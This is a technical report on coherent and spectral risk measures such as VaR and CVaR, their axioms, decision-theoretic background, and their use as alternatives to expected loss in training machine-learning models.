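# Coherent and spectral risk measures in place of expected loss, and their basis in decision theory

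## Expected loss and what it leaves out

A risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number, so that someone choosing between uncertain losses can rank them. The most familiar is expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Coherent risk measures are those that meet four conditions Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed for finance in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). Expected loss meets them, and so do many measures that give large losses more weight than their probability alone would. Spectral risk measures are coherent measures in which the weight of each loss depends on its rank among the possible losses. The same formulas appear in economics and philosophy as theories of how people choose, or ought to choose, under uncertainty. In machine learning, a model can be trained to minimise one of these measures instead of expected loss.

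### Learning as the minimisation of an average

A predictive model is a function $f$ that takes an input, such as the description of a house, and returns a prediction, such as its price. A loss function $\ell$ scores the prediction against the correct answer. The score is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the correct answer. A new case $Z$ (an input together with its correct answer) comes at random from the population on which the model will be used, so the loss on that case, $X = \ell(f, Z)$, is also random. Each model therefore has its own distribution of losses, and choosing between models means choosing between these distributions.

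The usual method compares them by their means and looks for the model with the smallest expected loss,

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f, Z)].$$

The difficulty, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, is that nobody knows the distribution of $Z$, so nobody can evaluate the quantity that learning is supposed to minimise. Practitioners therefore put the average over $n$ training cases $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in its place,

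$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i),$$

and pick the $f$ that makes this average smallest. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation. The step from the sample to the population rests on an assumption, namely that the training cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. Even then a sample can be unlucky, so theorists state their guarantees with two tolerances: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, the expected loss of the learned model lies within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any available model achieves. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, describe a great deal of learning theory as the search for the sample size that such a guarantee needs. The framework is still the standard one, and *Learning in Function Spaces* (2026) sets out supervised learning with the same two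 formulas.

Early results in learning theory concerned classifiers under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Holland and Tanabe point out that when a loss has only these two possible values, its mean determines its whole distribution. For example, an average of 0.03 can only come from errors in 3 percent of cases. Later theory kept the mean but let the loss take any value, so two models could have the same mean loss and very different distributions.

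### Two predictors

Suppose that two predictors, A and B, have the following losses over ten equally likely cases.

| Predictor | Losses, from smallest to largest | Mean | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 2.0 | 10 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.3 | 3 |

Anyone who minimises expected loss chooses A, but half of A's total loss comes from a single case. Its mean would still be 2.0 if it lost exactly 2 every time. Someone who deploys one of these predictors might well accept an extra 0.3 in average loss to avoid the loss of 10. Ranking by the mean rules out that trade for every use of the predictor. A defender of the mean can reply that a loss of 10 already counts as much as five losses of 2, and that anyone who finds it worse than that has chosen the wrong loss function. This is a serious reply, and much of the dispute over these measures is about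 whether it is right.

If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has an error rate of 1 percent and misses every sick patient. Holland and Tanabe list such class imbalance among the cases where the best average can go with very poor results, along with under-represented groups, populations that change after training, and rare catastrophes. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, trace reliance on averages to machine learning's usual starting point in classical probability theory. To show how little the average can reveal, they drew 500 numbers from a normal distribution and 500 from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often, and kept the non-negative ones as losses. The two sets had about the same mean, but the second had a much heavier tail of large losses. They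 conclude that average test error, the usual summary of a system's performance, is a poor one.

### Quantiles and value at risk

One alternative to the mean is to ask what level the loss will seldom exceed. Let $F_X(x)$ be the probability that the loss $X$ is at most $x$. The quantile at level $q$, for $q$ between 0 and 1, is the smallest loss at which this probability reaches $q$:

$$F_X^{-1}(q) = \min\{x : F_X(x) \ge q\}.$$

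For a finite list of equally likely losses, the quantile at level $q$ is the value a share $q$ of the way up the sorted list. At levels 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, the quantiles are 1, 2 and 10 for A, and 2, 3 and 3 for B.

In finance, a high quantile of the loss is called value at risk, or VaR. The VaR at level $\alpha$ is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most $1-\alpha$. If a bank's daily VaR at level 0.99 is five million euros, the bank will lose more than that on at most one day in a hundred on average, provided its probabilities are right.

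VaR ranks A ahead of B at level 0.8 and B ahead of A at level 0.95. The VaR of A is 2 at level 0.9 and 10 at any higher level, and it would still be 2 at level 0.9 if A's worst loss were 10,000. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, made the general objection that an investor who relies on VaR considers where the worst losses begin but neglects how large they are. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, described VaR as the main tool then used to measure risk, and complained that it can discourage diversification, the spreading of money over several investments. CVaR, which averages all the losses in the tail, has neither fault.

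### Law invariance and risk aversion

Expected loss and VaR are both law-invariant, meaning that they depend only on the probability distribution of the loss (its "law"). If A's loss of 10 moves from one of the ten equally likely cases to another, no law-invariant measure changes. Such measures are convenient because they can be computed from just a list of losses and their probabilities, but they are the same for any two situations with the same loss distribution. Suppose the losses belong to patients, and A's bad case always falls on the same small group. A law-invariant measure of the individual losses has the same value as if the bad case struck patients at random. To account for the difference, one has to consider the groups separately, for instance by measuring the average loss of each.

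Risk aversion is a preference for the less spread-out of two loss distributions with equal means. A and B have different means, but subtracting 0.3 from every loss of B gives seven losses of 1.7 and three of 2.7, with mean 2.0, the same as A. The adjusted B is less spread out than A in the sense that, for every number $k$ from 1 to 10, its $k$ largest losses add up to no more than the $k$ largest losses of A. Its largest loss is 2.7, compared with 10 for A, and its two largest add up to 5.4, compared with 12. The sums are equal only at $k = 10$, where both are 20. A risk-averse person therefore prefers the adjusted B to A.

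The definition does not rank A against the original B. The choice depends on how much extra average loss a person will accept for a thinner tail, and two risk-averse people can disagree about that.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures spread but counts good surprises along with bad ones. The variance of A is 7.6, and 1.2 of that comes from the six cases in which A did better than its mean. Fröhlich and Williamson object to variance for this reason, since a risk-averse person does not want to avoid an unexpectedly small loss.

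### Risk and ambiguity

So far the probabilities have been given. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this situation risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. Ambiguity means that the probabilities are unknown.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg devised a thought experiment that shows why the difference between known and unknown probabilities matters. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second contains 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn and wins 100 dollars if they are right. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No assignment of probabilities fits both attitudes. Someone who is indifferent between the colours in the second urn must give each a probability of one half, which is also the probability in the first urn,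 so they should be indifferent between the urns too. Ellsberg called people with these preferences ambiguity-averse. Some theorists think the preferences are a mistake that people should correct once they notice it. Fröhlich and Williamson consider them a reasonable response to missing information, and ask what non-circular argument could show that a single probability is the only rational way to represent belief.

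Machine learning involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even if the future resembled the past exactly, a finite training set would only approximate the true distribution. Often the future differs from the past. Fröhlich and Williamson give the example of a self-driving car that learned mostly on roads without snow and then has to drive in snow. This situation is harder than Ellsberg's second urn, where the proportion of red balls is at least fixed.

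In learning theory, "risk" also means expected loss, a usage that Holland and Tanabe trace to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work from 1939 onwards treated statistical inference as a decision problem. "Empirical risk" is the average loss over the training data, and *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) remarks that people outside learning theory often call this average the "loss function" too. To avoid confusion, the probability-weighted average loss is always called "expected loss" below, and "risk" on its own means uncertainty with known probabilities.

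Outcomes in this report are losses, so a larger number is always worse. Much of the finance literature, including Acerbi's paper, uses gains instead, and results originally stated for gains appear here with the sign reversed.

### A short history

In the early eighteenth century, the Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer exchanged letters about expected value and a game that seems to refute it as a way to value gambles. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if this takes $K$ tosses the player receives $2^K$ ducats. The expected payment is $2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 1 + 1 + \dots$, which is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utilities of the payments instead, with the logarithm as the utility function. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, derived the rule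 of maximising expected utility from axioms about preference. Their theories allow any rescaling of the outcomes but keep the probability-weighted average.

The risk measures in this report come from the opposite approach, which leaves the outcomes unchanged and changes their weights. Economists were the first to take it. *Risk Aversion in Quiggin and Yaari's Rank-Order Model of Choice under Uncertainty* (1987) credits the rank-dependent model, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank, to John Quiggin in 1982, and its elaboration to Menahem Yaari in 1984. In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), Yaari derived his version by changing one axiom of expected utility. David Schmeidler published a related theory for unknown probabilities in 1989.

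Actuaries arrived at the same formula while working out how to set premiums. An insurer that charges each customer only the expected claim makes no profit on average, and may go bankrupt if its probability model is wrong. In the 1990s Wang proposed setting the premium to the expected claim under distorted probabilities that give more weight to large claims.

In finance, the motive was regulatory, to determine how much capital a firm should hold against possible losses. Artzner and colleagues started from the properties a sensible risk measure should have. Two years later, Acerbi characterised the coherent measures that weight losses by rank, and summed up his result as "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". While writing the paper, published in 2002 as *Spectral measures of risk*, he learned from his colleague Dirk Tasche that Wang had published a strikingly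 similar theorem in 1995, before coherent measures had been defined. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) point to the strong links between the financial theory and the theory of preferences under risk and uncertainty.

Quiggin's and Yaari's successors had often used rank-dependent theories to describe how people choose. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that it is rational to choose this way. Machine learning researchers independently rediscovered parts of the theory. For example, a 2017 proposal to train models on the "average top-k loss", the mean of the $k$ largest losses, used CVaR under a new name. Fröhlich and Williamson brought these separate lines of work together for machine learning, restated the results in terms of losses, and connected them to the theory of imprecise probability, which replaces single probabilities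 with ranges. Research on that combination continues, for example in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026).

Financiers and theorists of imprecise probability arrived at the same conditions from different starting points, which Fröhlich and Williamson take as a sign that the conditions are well founded. This agreement is some evidence for the conditions, but a regulator who wants banks to stay solvent has reasons for them that may not apply to a classifier's errors. Each of the four conditions therefore has to be justified separately for classifiers.

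## The four axioms of a coherent risk measure

Artzner and colleagues had in mind a supervisor, such as a regulator or a futures exchange, who must decide how much capital to require against an uncertain loss. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two random losses on the same set of cases, so that it makes sense to add them or to compare them case by case. A risk measure $R$ is coherent if it has four properties for all such $X$ and $Y$, every constant $c$ and every $\lambda > 0$:

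- Monotonicity: if $X \le Y$ in every case, then $R(X) \le R(Y)$.
- Translation equivariance: $R(X + c) = R(X) + c$.
- Positive homogeneity: $R(\lambda X) = \lambda R(X)$.
- Subadditivity: $R(X + Y) \le R(X) + R(Y)$.

### Reasons for the axioms

Monotonicity is required because a position that never loses more than another should not need more capital. For models, it means that a model that does at least as well as another on every case must get a score at least as good. This is a weak condition, because one serious model seldom matches or beats another on every case. When each predictor's losses are sorted by size, A's loss is no larger than B's in nine positions and larger in the tenth, so monotonicity does not decide between them.

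Translation equivariance allows a supervisor to read $R(X)$ as an amount of money. If a firm adds $c$ in cash to a position, every possible loss falls by $c$, and the capital requirement should fall by the same amount. Similarly, a fixed fee of $c$ per prediction raises a model's score by $c$, so charging every model the same fee cannot change their ranking. Together with monotonicity, translation equivariance also limits how much errors in the recorded losses can change $R$. If $X$ and $Y$ differ by at most $d$ in every case, then $X \le Y + d$, so $R(X) \le R(Y) + d$, and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Hence $R$ never changes by more than the largest change in any single loss. *General risk measures for robust machine learning* (2019) derives this bound in the same way.

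Positive homogeneity requires risk to scale in proportion to the size of a position. Doubling a position doubles every possible loss and brings no diversification, since a position cannot hedge a copy of itself, so Artzner and colleagues let the capital requirement double as well. In machine learning, scaling is naturally read as a change of units. If one analyst records losses in euros and another in cents, their scores differ by a factor of 100 but they rank the models identically. Combined with translation equivariance, this gives $R(aX + b) = aR(X) + b$ for any $a > 0$, so changing the zero point also preserves the ranking. Switching from absolute to squared error can change the ranking, because it stretches the scale unevenly. Fröhlich and Williamson call it a critical assumption that losses lie on a linear scale, with zero dividing bad outcomes from good. The position of zero does not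 matter for ranking models, but the scale must still be linear, so that a rise in a sure loss from 9 to 10 counts as the same deterioration as a rise from 0 to 1.

Most of the controversy is about subadditivity. Artzner and colleagues held that a merger should not create extra risk, since the losses of one part may coincide with gains in the other. If a futures exchange used a measure without this property, a trader could sometimes post less margin by splitting positions $X$ and $Y$ between two accounts than by holding both in one. The property also helps a manager whose trading desks calculate their risk separately, because the sum of their figures is an upper bound for the whole firm. Similarly, if a model's loss is the cost of late parcels plus the cost of damaged ones, two teams can measure the risk of each part separately and know that the total risk is no greater than the sum of their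 results. This is convenient, but nobody would call a measure absurd for lacking subadditivity, as they might if it lacked monotonicity. A better argument for subadditivity in machine learning comes from optimisation.

### Acceptance sets

A supervisor can also begin with a simpler judgement, namely which losses are acceptable as they stand. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of these. The requirement for any loss is then the smallest sure amount that makes it acceptable when subtracted from it:

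$$R(X) = \inf\{m : X - m \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

Conversely, any risk measure $R$ determines an acceptance set, the losses with $R(X) \le 0$. Translation equivariance lets us recover $R$ from this set: $R(X - m) \le 0$ exactly when $m \ge R(X)$, so $R(X)$ is the smallest $m$ that makes $X - m$ acceptable.

Different standards of acceptability give different measures. A supervisor who accepts every loss with a mean of at most zero requires 2.0 for A and 2.3 for B, their expected losses. One who accepts only positions that can never lose anything requires 10 for A and 3 for B. One who tolerates a positive loss in at most one case in ten requires the VaR at level 0.9, which is 2 for A and 3 for B. For a model in use, the standard is usually a tolerance rather than zero, which is equivalent because $R(X) \le 3$ exactly when $X - 3$ is acceptable.

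The axioms correspond to the shape of the acceptance set. If $R$ is monotone, any loss that is never larger than an acceptable one is also acceptable. If $R$ is coherent, every positive multiple of an acceptable loss is acceptable, and so is the sum of any two acceptable losses. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability starts from the same kind of set, which in his theory contains the gambles that a person finds desirable. It includes every gamble that is sure to bring a gain and excludes every gamble that is sure to bring a loss. Walley's "upper prevision" of a gamble is the smallest sure loss that must be subtracted from it to make it desirable. In 2003, Pelessoni and Vicig proved that upper previsions and coherent risk measures are the same for bounded losses.

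### Value at risk and the standard deviation

VaR is monotone, translation equivariant and positively homogeneous, but not subadditive. Take two independent losses $X$ and $Y$, each equal to 100 with probability 4 percent and to 0 otherwise. Each has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95, because it exceeds 0 with a probability below 5 percent. Their sum exceeds 0 with probability $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84$ percent, so its VaR is 100. VaR can therefore discourage diversification, since holding $2X$ instead of $X + Y$ lowers the VaR to 0, even though the expected loss is still 8 and there is a 4 percent chance of losing 200.

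CVaR at the same level averages the worst 5 percent of outcomes. For $X$ alone, these consist of 4 percentage points with a loss of 100 and 1 with no loss, which gives $4/0.05 \times 1 = 80$. For the sum, both losses occur with probability 0.16 percent, and the remaining 4.84 points of the tail have a loss of 100, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.95}(X + Y) = \frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2,$$

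well below $80 + 80 = 160$. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) credits Acerbi and Tasche with the proof that CVaR satisfies all four axioms.

VaR at any level above one half is subadditive when the losses are jointly normal, because it then equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Föllmer and Weber extend this to elliptical distributions. However, the usual reason for looking beyond the mean is rare large errors, and losses with such errors are far from normal.

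Engineers often add a safety margin to the mean loss, such as one standard deviation. The resulting measure satisfies every axiom except monotonicity. Suppose one model loses 10 on every case, and another loses 10 on nine cases in ten and nothing on the tenth. The first has mean 10 and standard deviation 0, so it scores 10. The second has mean 9 and standard deviation 3, so it scores 12, even though its loss is never higher than the first model's.

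The trouble arises because the standard deviation can exceed the distance from the mean to the largest possible loss. In the example, that distance is 1. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, shows that the mean plus a suitable measure of spread is coherent exactly when the spread never exceeds this distance. The upper semideviation meets this condition. It is calculated like the standard deviation, except that deviations below the mean are set to zero. For the gamble above it equals $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, so the score becomes −0.05, which is rightly no worse than 0.

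| Candidate | Monotone | Translation equivariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Largest possible loss | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss in one chosen scenario | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance | no | no | no | no |

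A coherent risk measure is not necessarily prudent. Looking only at the loss in a single best-guess scenario is coherent, but Rockafellar calls this approach dangerous because it involves no hedging. He finds the expected loss perhaps too feeble and the largest possible loss very conservative. A weighted average of coherent measures is also coherent, and so is their maximum. For example, the largest of the mean losses of several patient groups is coherent, though not law-invariant. Under mild conditions, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions.

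### Convexity and optimisation

Subadditivity and positive homogeneity together make $R$ convex, which means that for $0 \le t \le 1$

$$R(tX + (1-t)Y) \le R(tX) + R((1-t)Y) = tR(X) + (1-t)R(Y).$$

A mixture of two losses is thus never worse than the corresponding average of their scores.

To see why this helps in training, let $\ell(\theta, z)$ be the loss on case $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. In linear and logistic regression with the usual losses, $\ell$ is convex in $\theta$ for every case. Convex functions are much easier to minimise than others, because any local minimum is also a global one, and a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a merely local dip. If $R$ is monotone and convex, then $R(\ell(\theta, Z))$ is convex in $\theta$ as well. For a point $\theta_t = t\theta_1 + (1-t)\theta_2$ between two parameter settings,

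$$R(\ell(\theta_t, Z)) \le R\big(t\,\ell(\theta_1, Z) + (1-t)\,\ell(\theta_2, Z)\big) \le t\,R(\ell(\theta_1, Z)) + (1-t)\,R(\ell(\theta_2, Z)).$$

The left inequality holds because $R$ is monotone and the loss at $\theta_t$ is no larger than the mixture in every case. The right one holds because $R$ is convex. By the same argument, if the loss is convex in the prediction, a model that averages the predictions of two others scores no worse than the average of their scores.

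The result fails without convexity of $R$. Let a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 mix the two independent losses from before into $\theta X + (1-\theta)Y$, which is linear in $\theta$. The VaR at level 0.95 is $100 \min(\theta, 1-\theta)$. It is 0 at both ends and rises to 50 in the middle, so a downhill search ends with everything on one loss. CVaR instead falls from 80 at the ends to 51.6 in the middle.

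Without monotonicity it fails too. Suppose a model loses 10 on nine of ten cases whatever its parameter, and $10|\theta|$ on the tenth, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1. Every loss is convex in $\theta$, and $\theta = 0$ is at least as good as any other choice on every case. The mean plus one standard deviation is $12 - 2|\theta|$, which is largest at $\theta = 0$, and minimising it pushes the model to the ends of the range, where it does worst. More generally, for losses $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a small increase in $x_i$ changes this score at the rate

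$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is negative for any loss more than one standard deviation below the mean. Training would try to make the model worse on its best cases. No monotone measure can create that incentive, and this remains true for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters and for which the convexity result therefore says little.

### Objections to positive homogeneity

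The best-known objection comes from finance, where doubling a large position may more than double its risk because selling it drives the price down. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, proposed replacing positive homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity. A convex risk measure is defined as monotone, translation equivariant and convex. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, introduced the same class independently, as David Heath, who helped formulate the original axioms, had done in 2000. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) uses these definitions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

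A measure that allows $R(2X) > 2R(X)$ must drop both positive homogeneity and subadditivity, because subadditivity alone implies $R(2X) \le 2R(X)$, as Scandolo and Acerbi point out in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*. It is also impossible to keep subadditivity and convexity while dropping only homogeneity, because for a monotone and translation equivariant measure with $R(0) = 0$, any two of the three properties imply the third.

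Föllmer and Schied construct convex measures from acceptance sets that limit an average penalty. Suppose a supervisor accepts a position if its mean squared loss, with gains counted as zero, is at most 1. A loss of 10 with probability 0.1 then requires capital of $10 - \sqrt{10} \approx 6.84$, and a loss of 20 with the same probability requires 16.84, more than twice as much. An exponential penalty gives the entropic risk measure, which is also convex.

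Föllmer and Weber also question the shape of a coherent measure's acceptance set, because a position that is acceptable stays acceptable at a million times the size. An investor who finds one acceptable position with a positive expected gain can therefore enlarge it without limit and still satisfy the risk constraint. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) shows that regulators who use a positively homogeneous measure cannot rule out in advance that some market will allow this, unless the measure is as conservative as the largest possible loss. The paper concludes that effective limits on portfolios need measures outside this class.

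Artzner and colleagues had anticipated the objection about liquidity. They replied that if selling a double position costs extra, the cost belongs in the loss. The loss on the double position is then larger than $2X$, so its requirement can exceed $2R(X)$ without violating the axiom. This reply works for liquidity, where the extra cost is real money and can be estimated, but it does not answer the objection about unlimited size, at least where positions can grow without such a cost.

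The objection is weaker for a model's losses, because nobody chooses how many units of a classifier's error to hold. Multiplying every loss by a constant usually only changes the unit, and in that case homogeneity is an advantage. Under the squared-penalty rule above, switching from euros to cents can change which of two models scores better, unless the supervisor also adjusts the limit of 1. The objection is stronger when many institutions use the same model, because one mistake then occurs everywhere at once. If a hospital system can absorb ten simultaneous errors but not a thousand, the harm grows faster than the number of errors, and either the loss or the measure has to account for that.

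### Objections to subadditivity

*Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?* (Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, 2006) considers mergers from an insurance regulator's perspective. An insurer with loss $X$ holds capital $R(X)$, and policyholders bear any shortfall, $\max(0, X - R(X))$. When two insurers merge and keep all their capital, the merged company's shortfall cannot exceed the sum of their separate shortfalls, because one company's surplus can cover the other's deficit. However, a subadditive requirement allows the merged company to hold less capital than the two held before, so policyholders can end up worse off in a year when both parts lose heavily.

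Dhaene and colleagues prove that if both losses can exceed their capital at the same time, a merger is guaranteed never to increase the shortfall only if $R(X + Y) \ge R(X) + R(Y)$. No risk measure therefore lets the regulator both reduce the capital required after such a merger and guarantee that the shortfall will not increase.

One could require only that a merger not increase the average shortfall. Any law-invariant measure that is translation equivariant and positively homogeneous meets this requirement for normally distributed losses, but CVaR can violate it for other distributions. In one counterexample, the first company's loss is uniform between 0 and 1. The second company's loss equals the first's whenever the first's exceeds 0.9, and is otherwise an independent uniform draw between 0 and 0.9. CVaR at level 0.85 requires capital of 0.925 for each company, or 1.85 in total, but only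 1.8 for the merged company. The average shortfall rises from a total of 0.0056 for the two separate companies to 0.01 for the merged one.

Dhaene and colleagues do not conclude, however, that regulators should abandon subadditive measures. Because capital is costly, they propose that a merger should not increase the sum of the average shortfall and $\varepsilon$ times the capital, where $\varepsilon$ is the cost of a unit of capital. In the counterexample, the merger saves 0.05 of capital and adds about 0.0044 to the average shortfall, so it meets the condition if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.0875. VaR at level $1 - \varepsilon$ always satisfies the condition and minimises this sum for each company. Every subadditive requirement that is never below that VaR, including CVaR at the same level, also satisfies the condition. The result supports VaR as a rule for setting capital when the regulator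 measures the remaining risk separately by the average shortfall, but not as a measure of how bad a loss distribution is.

Dhaene and colleagues find the word "coherent" somewhat misleading because it suggests that any other measure is inadequate, although the right axioms depend on how the measure is used. Their own objection assumes that a fixed amount of capital is set aside and that somebody bears any loss beyond it. It therefore does not apply to a score that is only used to rank models, not to set capital. It would apply if a company used CVaR to set reserves against its models' errors, then cut the total because two divisions had pooled their reserves.

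## Coherent risk as the worst case over reweighted data

Every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected loss, the largest that can result from changing the probabilities of the cases within certain limits. Coherent measures differ only in those limits. This result links the four axioms to methods that protect a model against wrong probabilities. It also raises the question of whether disliking large losses amounts to distrusting one's own probabilities.

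### The representation theorem

Suppose there are $n$ cases, and the loss $X$ takes the value $x_i$ in case $i$. A reweighting $q = (q_1, \dots, q_n)$ gives the cases new probabilities, which are non-negative and sum to one. According to the representation theorem, $R$ is coherent if and only if there is a non-empty set $\mathcal{Q}$ of reweightings such that, for every loss $X$,

$$R(X) = \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_q[X] = \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i x_i.$$

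For expected loss, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the original probabilities. For the largest possible loss, it contains every reweighting. For the largest of several group means, it contains one reweighting per group, which spreads all the weight over that group's members.

To prove one direction, suppose $R$ has this form. It is monotone because the weights are non-negative, and translation equivariant because they sum to one. It is positively homogeneous because expectations scale with the loss. It is subadditive because every $q$ in the set satisfies $\mathbb{E}_q[X+Y] = \mathbb{E}_q[X] + \mathbb{E}_q[Y] \le R(X) + R(Y)$, so the largest value of the left side, $R(X+Y)$, is also at most $R(X) + R(Y)$.

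For the other direction, Fröhlich and Williamson use a standard fact of convex analysis. A function that is positively homogeneous and subadditive (and closed, a condition explained below) is the "support function" of a closed convex set, which means that

$$R(X) = \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_i q_i x_i, \qquad \mathcal{Q} = \Big\{q : \sum_i q_i y_i \le R(Y) \text{ for every loss } Y\Big\}.$$

Geometrically, the graph of $R$ is a convex cone with its tip at the origin. Through each of its points passes a flat plane that never rises above the graph, and $q$ is the slope of such a plane. So far the entries of $q$ could be any numbers, and the other two axioms turn them into probabilities:

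- Let $Y$ be −1 in case $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Monotonicity gives $R(Y) \le R(0) = 0$, so $-q_i \le 0$. No weight is negative.
- Let $Y$ be 1 in every case, and then −1 in every case. Translation equivariance gives $R(1) = 1$ and $R(-1) = -1$, so the weights sum to at most 1 and to at least 1.

The mean plus one standard deviation is also a support function, but it is not monotone because its set contains negative weights. For the model that loses 10 on nine cases in ten and nothing on the tenth, which scored 12 under this rule, the weights are 0.133 on each of the nine bad cases and −0.2 on the good one. They sum to one, but they are not probabilities, and the negative weight lowers the risk score when the model does worse on its best case.

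With finitely many cases the theorem needs no further condition. With infinitely many, $R$ must be closed: if losses with $R \le c$ converge to some loss, that loss must also have $R \le c$. Föllmer and Weber give the exact form of this requirement for several classes of losses. Without it, the set may have to include "finitely additive" probabilities, under which the chances of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the chance that one of them occurs. They also give the version for convex risk measures, in which each distribution carries a penalty $a(q)$ and

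$$R(X) = \sup_q \{\mathbb{E}_q[X] - a(q)\}.$$

In the coherent case the penalty is either zero or infinite, so a distribution counts fully or not at all.

### The reweightings behind CVaR

For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every reweighting that multiplies the probability of each case by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. At level 0.8 the limit is a factor of five. Each of predictor A's ten cases has probability 0.1, so none may receive more than 0.5. To make the expected loss as large as possible, one puts 0.5 on the loss of 10 and the remaining 0.5 on a loss of 2:

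$$\text{CVaR}_{0.8}(A) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6.$$

For B, the same procedure puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two losses of 3, so the result is 3. At $\alpha = 0$ the limit is a factor of one, so no reweighting is possible and the result is the expected loss. At $\alpha = 0.9$ a single case can take all the weight, so A's result is 10.

The two numbers 6 and 3 generally come from different distributions, since the cases that are worst for A need not be worst for B. Each number therefore bounds one predictor's loss separately. If the true probabilities lie anywhere in the set, A's expected loss is at most 6 and B's is at most 3. The same bounds apply to the average loss in any group that makes up at least a fifth of the cases, even if nobody has identified the group in advance, because restricting attention to such a group multiplies the weight of its members by at most five.

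### Distributionally robust optimisation

Engineers who distrust their data can start from the set instead of the measure. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the model whose worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions, the "ambiguity set", is smallest:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f, Z)].$$

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace the method to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes many that ample data would rule out. Since 2013, researchers have often used sets of distributions close to a reference distribution, typically the empirical distribution, which gives each of $n$ training cases the weight $1/n$.

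By the representation theorem, the inner part of this problem is a coherent risk measure whenever the ambiguity set is the same for every model. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) uses this argument to prove that the risk measure is coherent when the set is calibrated from data. Conversely, minimising any coherent measure means solving a distributionally robust problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the correspondence to problems in which an agent acts repeatedly, and calls $\mathcal{Q}$ the "risk envelope".

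Taking the worst case over reweighted data protects only against changes in how often the observed cases occur. It does not help the self-driving car that learned on roads without snow to drive in snow, because no reweighting of its data contains snow. Kuhn and colleagues also describe sets of distributions that can include cases missing from the data. These sets are based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move between cases to turn one distribution into another. Within a distance $r$ of the data, the expected loss can exceed the training average by at most $rL$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as the case changes. The worst case over such a set is still a coherent measure, but it depends on the loss at unobserved cases, so the observed losses are not enough to calculate it.

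### Divergence balls and the variance penalty

A common way to limit reweighting is through a divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Choose a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1) = 0$, and for $n$ equally likely cases define

$$D_\varphi(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(n q_i).$$

Here $nq_i$ is the factor by which the weight of case $i$ has changed. The reweightings with $D_\varphi(q) \le r$ form a "ball" of radius $r$ around the data. The ball always contains the original weights, so it is not empty, and the largest expected loss over the ball is a coherent risk measure. This measure is also law-invariant, because swapping the weights of two cases does not change the divergence. CVaR is an example, with a $\varphi$ that is zero up to $1/(1-\alpha)$ and infinite beyond.

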